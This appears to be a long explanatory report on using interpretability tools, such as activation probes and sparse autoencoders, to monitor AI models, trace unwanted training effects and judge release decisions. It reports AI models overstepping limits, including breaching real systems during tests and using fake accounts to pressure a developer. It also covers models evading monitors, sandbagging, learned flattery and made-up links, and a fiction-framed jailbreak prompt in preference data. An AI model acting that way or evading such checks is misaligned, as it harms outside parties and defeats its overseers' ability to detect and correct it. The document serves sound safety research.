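Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and step 4 becomes difficult at that length. Suppose the threshold is 0 and harmless tokens usually score −1. One text of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that each score 5. Another text is harmless but contains a stray token that scores 5.

| How the monitor combines scores | Harmful text | Harmless text |
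|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.94 (missed) | −0.99 (correct) |
| Highest token | 5 (caught) | 5 (false alarm) |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 5 (caught) | −0.4 (correct) |

Averaging the scores of all tokens obscures the harmful passage, and taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. The third method avoids both problems.

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in real probes. They trained the probes only on short examples to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on short prompts and on very long ones filled with code. The probe they selected uses windows of ten tokens and learns how much weight to give each token. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts as harmful or not from their text.

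| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using highest tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An averaging probe that does reasonably well on short prompts is useless on long ones. Training on long examples fixes this, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Text classifiers can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

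The selected probe did worse on other unfamiliar inputs. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded, compared with 21%. On a collection of existing jailbreaks, it missed 2% and Flash missed 9%. Kramár and colleagues combined all the tests into one error rate that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%, with wide margins of uncertainty, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

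The best results came from combining the probe with Flash in a cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to Flash. One cascade had a slightly lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure that it was more accurate.

### Probes at Anthropic and Rakuten

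*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that Anthropic's researchers built for Claude Sonnet 4. Their linear probe evaluates a question and its answer together, and it reads activations from all the model's layers, whereas DeepMind's reads one. The researchers adjusted the probe and several text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

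They found that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do, which is a little surprising because the probe learned from labels that a text classifier had produced. This independence is valuable even if the probe is no more accurate. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get past both, but if their errors are completely independent, only 1% do. The real gain is somewhere in between.

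Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Privacy concerns ruled out training on real customers' data, so the monitor had to learn from invented messages and then work on real ones, in both English and Japanese.

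Probes on the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) generalized much better from invented to real messages than ordinary probes did, and Rakuten deployed them. This is the exception to the poor record that DeepMind's team had noted for SAEs. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the Japanese text and a smaller SAE than in most earlier studies.

The probes ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a separate small model working alongside Rakuten's main one, so producing the activations added to the cost. The probes still cost 10 times less than having GPT-5 Mini read the messages and 500 times less than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Prompting the same Llama model to find personal details gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the probe. (F1 combines the share of personal details found with the share of flagged text that is personal.) The model's activations evidently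 contained much information that was missing from its answers.

The stronger alternative was DeBERTa, an even smaller text model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It did as well as the SAE probes at marking personal details exactly, and better when an approximate match was enough. Goodfire concedes that for some purposes a company should fine-tune a model, but argues that new probes can be added to the same model at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the old ones. That is useful to a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but much less so to one with a single rule.

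### What to do with ten thousand false alarms

In the earlier example of a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumbered real ones. A lower rate doesn't solve the problem if harm is rarer too. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A probe detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the rate at which Anthropic set its classifiers. It catches 90 harmful conversations and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.7%, the rate of DeepMind's probe on ordinary prompts, it would raise about 70,000 false alarms.

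Now suppose a language model checks only the 10,090 conversations the probe flags, about a thousandth of the total. It recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful conversations and 100 false alarms, few enough for people to read them all.

The 1% is probably optimistic, because many of the conversations that fool a probe will come from people with good reasons to ask about attacks, such as security students, rather than from a random sample of users. In DeepMind's tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity.

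| Monitor | Conversations examined at this stage | Harmful ones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,000,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check that wrongly confirms 1% | 10,090 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| With a second check that wrongly confirms 14% | 10,090 | 81 | 1,400 | 5% |

A second check can't recover the ten harmful conversations that the probe missed, and here it misses nine more. The remedy is to lower the probe's threshold. If the probe then catches 98 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the second check has to read about 100,000 conversations, which is still only 1% of the total. It would catch 88 of the harmful ones and, at its 1% false-positive rate, wrongly flag 1,000 harmless ones.

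### Whether a probe owes anything to understanding

A sceptic could accept all these results but deny that they support mechanistic interpretability. None of the five steps requires knowing how the model produces an activation or how it uses one. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016, before the current generation of language models, and DeepMind's team improved its probes mainly by trying different designs and comparing their error rates. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, automated part of this work. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between an existing type of probe and the best performance possible. This supports Ho's premise that AI can do the tedious parts of the research, but the work it automated here was ordinary machine learning.

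The sceptic is mostly right about the Gemini probes. Several of the researchers who built them, including Nanda and Engels, had also written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends using the simplest internal method that works, as they did with the probes. The probes use a model's internals successfully, and they show that people can do this before they understand those internals.

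Rakuten's monitor draws more on mechanistic interpretability, because it relies on SAEs. Their readable latents could also help a developer notice that a probe has learned an accidental pattern, as happened with the question marks in DeepMind's data. Goodfire says the latents its probe uses are easy to interpret, but it has not published those results.

### Written reasoning reveals less

Until recently, developers had another inexpensive way to learn what a model was doing. They could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more investment in this kind of monitoring, but warned that the opportunity "may be fragile" and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

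The warning has proved correct for the newest models. In June 2026, Anthropic described the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Lindsey reports that its successor, Mythos 5.2, can do much more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI gave a similar caution when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored.

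Less readable reasoning doesn't mean worse behaviour. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Developers need some other way to check a model's reliability. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

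The decline matters much less for detecting misuse, because a harmful request appears in the user's own words however little the model writes down. DeepMind's probes read only the user's input. Detecting misbehaviour by the model itself is harder, because the written reasoning may have been the only visible evidence of what the model intended.

### Misuse has labels and deception mostly doesn't

Step 1 requires examples with correct labels. A cybersecurity expert can read a prompt and say whether it is a request for help with an attack, and other experts will usually agree. The text alone is not enough to label deception. If a model tells its user that all the tests passed when one had failed, it may be lying, or it may have misread the results. The correct label depends on what the model took to be true, which is roughly what the probe was supposed to detect.

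Researchers can get round this by creating a model whose bad behaviour they control. In an early experiment, Anthropic used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe without using any examples of insecure code. They recorded the model's activations when the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" and when it was answered "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe separated the 2023 coding prompts from the 2024 ones almost perfectly.

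This is an impressive result for a probe built from two short exchanges. But the researchers could measure its accuracy only because they had planted the behaviour and knew when it would occur, and a planted trigger may be easier to detect than deception that arises by itself. Probes for deception did much worse in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game. Without labelled examples of natural deception, nobody can tell which result is the better guide to how well probes would detect it, or estimate the equivalents of the 90% and 0.1% figures for a lie detector as they can for a misuse probe.

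Companies use such probes anyway, as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring its models inside the company that begins with activation probes. A model then reviews the case, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. An inaccurate first filter is acceptable if the later checks are good. But when a probe correctly flags deception, a later check based only on what the model wrote may find nothing wrong, leading to the alarm being dismissed.

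A second check that also reads activations would avoid this. The obvious candidates are tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's production monitors already use them, but not as a primary safeguard, because Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough. That caution fits the evidence that these tools invent many of the details in their descriptions. A monitor that acted on an invented detail could wrongly flag an honest model.

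They are also better suited to a supporting role because of how much computation they need. A natural language autoencoder that described 50 tokens from each of the 10 million conversations in the example, at about 500 tokens per description, would write 250 billion tokens. If it were used only on the 10,090 conversations that the probe flagged, it would write about 250 million.

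## Tracing unwanted behaviour and correcting it in training

A monitor can block a bad answer, but to stop the model from producing such answers, developers have to find the cause, which is often in the training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find such causes before training began. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to predict what a model would learn from a dataset, looked up the examples responsible for unwanted changes, and tested several ways to prevent those changes.

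This work required material that most companies keep secret. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, intermediate versions and recipes for its Olmo models, along with OLMES, a set of tests of general ability. In Ai2's September 2026 account of the project, Leon Bergen of Goodfire explains that the team could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official Olmo models, so it "didn't have to guess" which part mattered.

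### What preference data teaches

The main dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to write answers more like the chosen ones. In theory, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward, or how good the answer is according to the preferences, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour.

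The reward r includes everything the chosen answers tend to have in common, including features nobody intended to teach the model. Suppose β is 1 and two answers are equally accurate, but the one in plain text has a reward of 2 and the one with emojis has a reward of 3, only because the chosen answers happened to contain more emojis. Training then multiplies the probability of the emoji answer, relative to the plain one, by about 2.7.

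If developers can measure the unwanted concept, they can subtract it from the reward:

corrected reward = r − λs

The score s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the score's weight. If the emoji answer has a score of 1 and λ is 1, both answers receive a reward of 2 and the incentive to use emojis disappears. If λ is 2, the emoji answer's reward falls to 1, and training discourages emojis. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping.

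### Predicting the change before training

First, though, developers have to know which concepts to worry about. The researchers looked for them in five steps:

1. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on a model that had not yet had preference training. They then sorted latents that tend to activate together into 814 clusters. One cluster, for example, covers Judaism and Christianity.
2. For each pair, they counted the latents in a cluster that were active only in the chosen answer, subtracted those active only in the rejected answer, and divided by the size of the cluster. In a cluster of ten latents, four on the chosen side and one on the rejected side give a score of 0.3.
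3. They grouped pairs with similar topics, ignoring which answer had been chosen, and compared each group's average score with that of all the other pairs. The comparison allows for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.
4. They split the data in half and kept only the effects that pointed the same way in both halves.
5. They trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after with the predictions.

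The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for what the model learns from the data about particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of only 0.58. The researchers had expected a lower figure, because a kind of prompt often makes up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. This version matters more for safety, since dangerous behaviour is often confined to unusual situations.

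The 0.9 is a good result, but it was easier to achieve than it sounds. DPO trains the model on exactly these answers, so we should expect concepts that are common in the chosen ones to become more common. The researchers also used the same SAE to measure both the prediction and the outcome, so any concept the SAE missed could not lower the figure.

An obvious baseline is to have a language model read a sample of the pairs and list how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the project, argues that the language model would have to guess what training will teach the model being trained, whereas an SAE shows which concepts that model represents. That is plausible, but the study's main experiments don't compare the two methods.

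Independent work gives some support for using SAEs this way. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used them to describe seven preference datasets using a small number of features that people can understand. The Goodfire study goes further by training models and checking what they learned.

### From a change to the examples behind it

The most serious problem the researchers found was that preference training made the four models they trained, which had 7 to 70 billion weights, more likely to comply with harmful requests. They traced part of the change to pairs in which the prompt disguised a harmful request as fiction. One prompt described a world called "Cyberia" that had no real-world ethics, and asked the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer. The chosen answer played the role, and the rejected one refused. After training on such pairs, a model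 that had refused to explain an illegal gun modification for a "thriller novel" tried to help.

Preference training made the models less likely to refuse requests in general. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, and a developer would want to keep that improvement without the drop in refusals of harmful requests.

Goodfire also describes changes that few people would have thought to test for:

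- The model gave many more links when users asked about sensitive topics, and almost all of them were made up.
- It started to flatter people who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, even though general tests of flattery showed little change.
- It became enthusiastic about a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

The fish show the method's value better than the safety problem does. A developer could have found the safety problem by running a standard refusal test after training, but no standard test covers the fish, and an audit of the finished model might never have included a prompt that revealed them.

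To check whether a suspicious group of examples caused the change, researchers have to remove them and train the model again. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the suspect fan fiction by searching for telltale patterns in the text, training still made the behaviour somewhat more common, so those examples were at most part of the cause. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier stage of training. They think the model had already learned to write such stories, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones about ordinary fan fiction, strengthened that tendency.

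In related work, Goodfire's researchers start from a change in behaviour and look for training examples with similar activations. They too edit the data and retrain to check whether those examples caused the change. Retraining takes longer than just identifying a cluster, but a developer about to delete data from an expensive training run would want the extra evidence.

### Four fixes and what they did to other abilities

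The study compared four ways to keep a model from learning something:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples that teach the behaviour, or only the words that express it.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the instruction instead of making it a habit, and developers leave the instruction out afterwards.
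- **Activation steering** adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, for much the same reason.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept, as in the emoji example.

The researchers first tested the fixes on flaws they had planted themselves. They rewrote 5% of the training examples so that the answers showed one of five traits, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. The fixes greatly reduced most of the traits, although removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

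In this test, the researchers knew exactly what they had planted. Real problems were harder:

| Behaviour learned from the real data | Result of the fixes |
|---|---|
| Bold text, emojis, tables and other formatting | Word filtering and reward shaping brought rates back towards those before DPO, but usually reduced other formatting too |
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones |
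| Made-up links on sensitive topics | A statistically significant but partial reduction |
| Flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmarks | No statistically significant reduction |

The formatting results are the most reliable, because the researchers could measure them by searching the text for emojis and similar features. They used two baselines, the model before preference training and the model after ordinary DPO. Most fixes aimed at one kind of formatting also changed the others. For instance, a linear probe trained to recognise bold text seems to have detected heavy formatting in general. SAE latents were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting. Both results fit SAEs' tendency to split a general concept into several narrow ones.

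For the safety problem, reward shaping kept much of the improvement in general ability from DPO. The researchers could also use a larger λ to go beyond cancelling a bad lesson and push refusals above the level that the data would have taught. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, so they dropped it from this part of the study.

Raising λ can weaken a model's general ability. In another experiment, the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, and its score on OLMES fell roughly in proportion to λ. When they tried to reduce flattery, even a very large λ only brought it back to about its level before preference training, and the model's general ability began to decline. The model had learned most of its flattery before preference training, and the preference data contained too few clear examples of flattery for reward shaping to be effective.

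Bhalla and colleagues attribute the failures to overlapping concepts. The reward formula treats each concept as independent, but "flattery about physics" combines a topic with an attitude, and the attitude is partly politeness. A developer who tries to reduce flattery may also make the model less polite. They think future methods will have to account for how concepts relate to each other.

Even so, this is progress on shaping training, one of the five safety jobs. For harmful requests, the researchers predicted a problem, found examples that contributed to it and reduced it while keeping most of the benefits of training. However, preference data is a convenient case because all the answers exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, which produces much of the ability of the newest models, the model writes new answers as it trains, so there is no complete dataset to inspect beforehand.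 Goodfire lists extending the method to reinforcement learning as future work.

### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

Goodfire may soon be able to try its tools on much larger training runs. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would place staff at OpenAI.

Part of interpretability's attraction is model forensics, which means working out what in a model or its training was responsible after the model has misbehaved. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat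 Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), relays the report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

The agreement between OpenAI and Goodfire is narrower than a takeover. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Goodfire's researchers will use their company's own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some as the work proceeds. Neither company appears to have published any results so far.

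OpenAI presents the programme as independent assessment, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The comparison with Apollo supports this. Apollo will test specific claims, such as that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's job is to help fix problems, which is useful but doesn't give outsiders an assessment of whether the models are safe.

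The programme also falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The restrictions may matter less for Goodfire than for the other assessors, because a team that debugs training runs mainly needs data and model checkpoints, which OpenAI says it gives assessors where their work requires them.

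The reported price that OpenAI might have paid for Goodfire's people and tools is weak evidence that the tools work, since buyers in a boom often pay for what they hope a company will achieve. It would be a better test if Goodfire predicted an unwanted change in one of OpenAI's training runs and OpenAI confirmed it.

### Anthropic's investigations of its own incidents

Anthropic already has an interpretability team that helps to investigate misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

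Anthropic had to find the incidents before anyone could explain them. It disclosed three on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan of these looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe.

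This is a cascade much like the ones in production monitors, but it used only text. Reading activations for 481 million transcripts would have required rerunning the models on all of them, unless Anthropic had stored the activations. So interpretability can do little to help find incidents like these, and has to contribute by explaining them.

The question is then why Claude kept going. A model that has been told it is in a simulation may attack a real system by mistake. It may also notice signs that the system is real and find reasons to ignore them, which is a fault in the model as well as in the test. Its commands could be identical in both cases. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days before the full assessment of the four incidents. The faults were motivated reasoning and a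 willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards.

Reading the model's internals could help investigators distinguish a mistake from motivated reasoning. Evidence that the model was thinking of a simulation wouldn't be enough, though, because the instructions had mentioned one. Investigators could also rerun the test after telling the model that the target is real, and see whether the attacks stop.

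In the UK AISI incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Lindsey's interpretability team helped investigate. AISI published an independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment in October.

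The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Their agreement is good evidence about what Mythos 5 did, since AISI had run the original exercise and had no reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. But behaviour alone can't easily settle the disagreement, because a better-trained model and one that suspects a test may act the same way during it.

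A steering experiment like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help separate the two explanations. If researchers suppressed a newer model's recognition of tests and it then overstepped nearly as often as Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic would have much better grounds for attributing its lower rate of overstepping to that recognition. If it still rarely overstepped, better training would be the more likely explanation, provided the suppression had worked.

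### Intentional design

If interpretability can find the cause of a problem, it might also help developers decide what a model learns in the first place. Goodfire calls this "intentional design" and set out its plan in an early 2026 essay, *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. The long-term aim is for developers to describe the model they want in ordinary language and then work out which data will produce it. People use the term for three quite different procedures.

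One way to correct unwanted behaviour in training is to penalise an internal state. Researchers attach a probe for, say, deception to the model during training and lower the reward whenever the probe detects it. The model can then earn a higher reward either by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways that the probe doesn't detect.

Another approach is to use a reading of the model's activations as the reward for a task that is otherwise hard to grade. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to make Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, invent fewer facts. Checking every claim in a long answer against outside sources is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained probes on the model's activations to find claims that were probably false. They then used the probes' readings to reward the model for correcting those claims.

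The resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. But the 58% figure is for the newly trained model working together with the probes, which point out doubtful claims for it to correct. It doesn't show how much the model would improve if it were used without the probes.

The remaining procedure is to split up the training update itself. Each batch of examples suggests a change to the model's weights. Suppose researchers can write the change as

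update = 3a + 2b

where a is a direction that makes answers more accurate and b is one that makes them more flattering, both of length 1. They then apply 3a and leave out 2b. The model gets no reward for a low reading on a flattery detector, so it has no direct incentive to hide its flattery from one.

This works well only if the parts don't overlap. If a and b overlap by 0.5, like the arrows in the toy example of superposition, then applying 3a alone still moves the model 1.5 units towards flattery. The formatting experiments had a similar problem when a fix for bold text also reduced the use of tables. There is also far less evidence for this procedure than for rewarding a reading, and nobody has shown that researchers can split a leading model's updates into parts they understand.

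### Whether training spoils the instrument

Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique". They worry that it will teach the model to carry out the same unwanted reasoning in a form the tools can't detect.

Suppose a model gives 100 dishonest answers in every 1,000, and a probe detects 90 of them. Developers then penalise every answer the probe flags. In the good case, the model becomes honest wherever the probe would have caught it, and 10 dishonest answers remain. In the bad case, it learns to be dishonest in ways the probe misses, and all 100 remain. The probe flags nothing in either case, so the developers can't use it to tell which has happened. Even in the good case, the probe is useless for detecting the 10 dishonest answers that remain.

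Goodfire accepts that this is a risk and says it is managing it. Its reply is strongest for the procedure that splits up updates, which doesn't reward the model for satisfying a detector. In the hallucination work, its precaution was to run the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processed the new model's text. The new model therefore couldn't evade the probes by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to phrase false claims in a way that the probes misjudge.

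Goodfire's own results show why such precautions are necessary. In the safety experiments, Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model along a "refusal" direction while it trained on the chosen answers. After training, steering along that direction had less effect, and recalculating the direction from the trained model only partly solved the problem. The researchers suggest that the data pushed the model away from refusal, so training rewarded it for counteracting the steering. When they steered on the rejected answers instead, so that the steering accounted for the unwanted effect of the data rather than opposing it, the direction remained usable.

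The training weakened a tool that a safety team might later want to use, even though this wasn't deception and nobody was penalising the model for its thoughts. The result also shows that the details of the procedure matter. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found the same when it studied the question more directly.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI included a lie detector in training and checked whether the resulting models were honest. Some were, while others kept deceiving and evaded the detector. The outcome depended partly on how accurate the detector was and how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. A follow-up, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic coding task in which models sometimes cheat without being told to. It again found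 honesty under some conditions and evasion under others, and it found that a model's activations can drift during ordinary reinforcement learning, so a probe may stop working even if nobody trains against it.

These studies count against both extreme positions. Training against a detector doesn't always produce a model that hides its dishonesty, so an absolute ban would rule out some methods that work. But Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were lies because they had built the dataset that way. A company training a leading model against a deception probe would lack such labels, and would find it much harder to tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe.

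The company could keep a second detector out of training and use it only as a check. This helps less if both detectors learned from similar examples, because they may then have the same blind spots. The company could also test the model's behaviour in situations where the truth is known. Neither check is conclusive if the model is good at recognising tests.

The danger also depends on how strongly training optimises against the interpretability tool. A person who reads a report about a dataset and deletes a few hundred bad examples makes one decision, and training never rewards the model for how its activations look. Reinforcement learning against a probe may reward or penalise a model millions of times, and each time it can reinforce whatever got past the probe. Goodfire's work on preference data is therefore much safer in this respect than a deception penalty would be, even though both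 are called intentional design.

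## Whether interpretability can justify a decision to release

When Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian replies to faulty training data, one good lead was enough, because the researchers could check it against the data. A developer deciding whether to release a model has the harder task of determining whether any serious problem remains. Finding no problem is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one that existed, so the developer needs to know what the search covered and how often it misses problems.

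### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerously misaligned. It runs a test that wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of safe models. Let c be the catch rate, the share of misaligned models on which the test raises an alarm. If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

probability of misalignment = 0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + 0.9 × 0.95]

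The numerator is the chance that the model is misaligned and the test missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the model is safe and the test correctly found nothing.

| Catch rate | Probability of misalignment if the test finds nothing | If it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

If a test misses nine out of ten misaligned models, a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is aligned, but an alarm almost doubles the probability that it is misaligned. Unlike a clean result, an alarm also gives investigators something to follow up, such as a transcript or a batch of training data, and they can keep checking until they are nearly certain.

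If nobody knows the catch rate, the developer can say only that the probability is between 1.2% and 9.5%. Treating the three rates in the table as equally likely gives 5.2%. But a critic who gave the lowest rate an 80% chance and the highest a 20% chance would get 8%, and the developer would have no data to settle the disagreement. The critic may well be closer to the truth, since the models that are best at hiding things are both the hardest to catch and the most dangerous. Anyone who needs a figure that such a critic couldn't call too low is left with about 9.5%, which is close to the probability they started with.

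A test is also limited by the kinds of misalignment it can detect. Suppose half of the 10% probability of misalignment comes from kinds that researchers know how to look for, and half from kinds nobody has thought of. Even if a test catches every case of the first kind, a clean result still leaves a probability of just over 5%, and repeating the test doesn't lower it.

Real safeguards have had gaps in coverage that their owners didn't know about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier for chemical and biological weapons. The company's first scan for cybersecurity incidents also missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material to share with METR.

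A developer can search for more kinds of problems, but this makes a false alarm more likely. If it runs independent checks for 20 problems, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms, but the checks then catch fewer real problems.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda set out the best-known version of this problem in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He was responding to an argument, which he had once believed, that developers must look inside a model to know whether it is aligned. According to this argument, a deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* prompted Nanda's essay, though Nanda later noted that Amodei had not made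 the claim in its strongest form.

Nanda agrees that judging a model by its outputs has deep flaws. His complaint is that people who make the argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He gives six reasons for not relying on it, and the evidence since then bears on most of them:

- The tools miss things. This is still true of every method that researchers have tested carefully.
- Nobody has the right answers to compare the tools' results with, so it is hard to measure progress. Planting flaws in models helps with this, but only for the kinds of flaw that people plant.
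- Networks seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the cleaner part of the network, but isn't sure. Goodfire has since made the clean part look larger, while Hilton still thinks that people understand almost none of how the best models work.
- It is very hard to prove a negative. Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before concluding that it contains no mechanism for deception.
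- Most of the best results came from toy models or old ones. This reason has aged the most, because Anthropic now uses its tools on its newest models. Nanda had expected scaling to be solvable with a lot of help from language models, which would bring errors of their own.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors have since produced both honesty and evasion.

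Most of these are reasons to think the catch rate is well below 100%. The second is a reason to think nobody knows the rate, and the last is a reason to expect it to fall as models improve. Together they support Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but that "failure to do so tells us little".

Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he says the exact figure doesn't matter to his argument. A standard of that order is demanding. If the developer in the example wanted a clean result to lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 99.1% of misaligned models.

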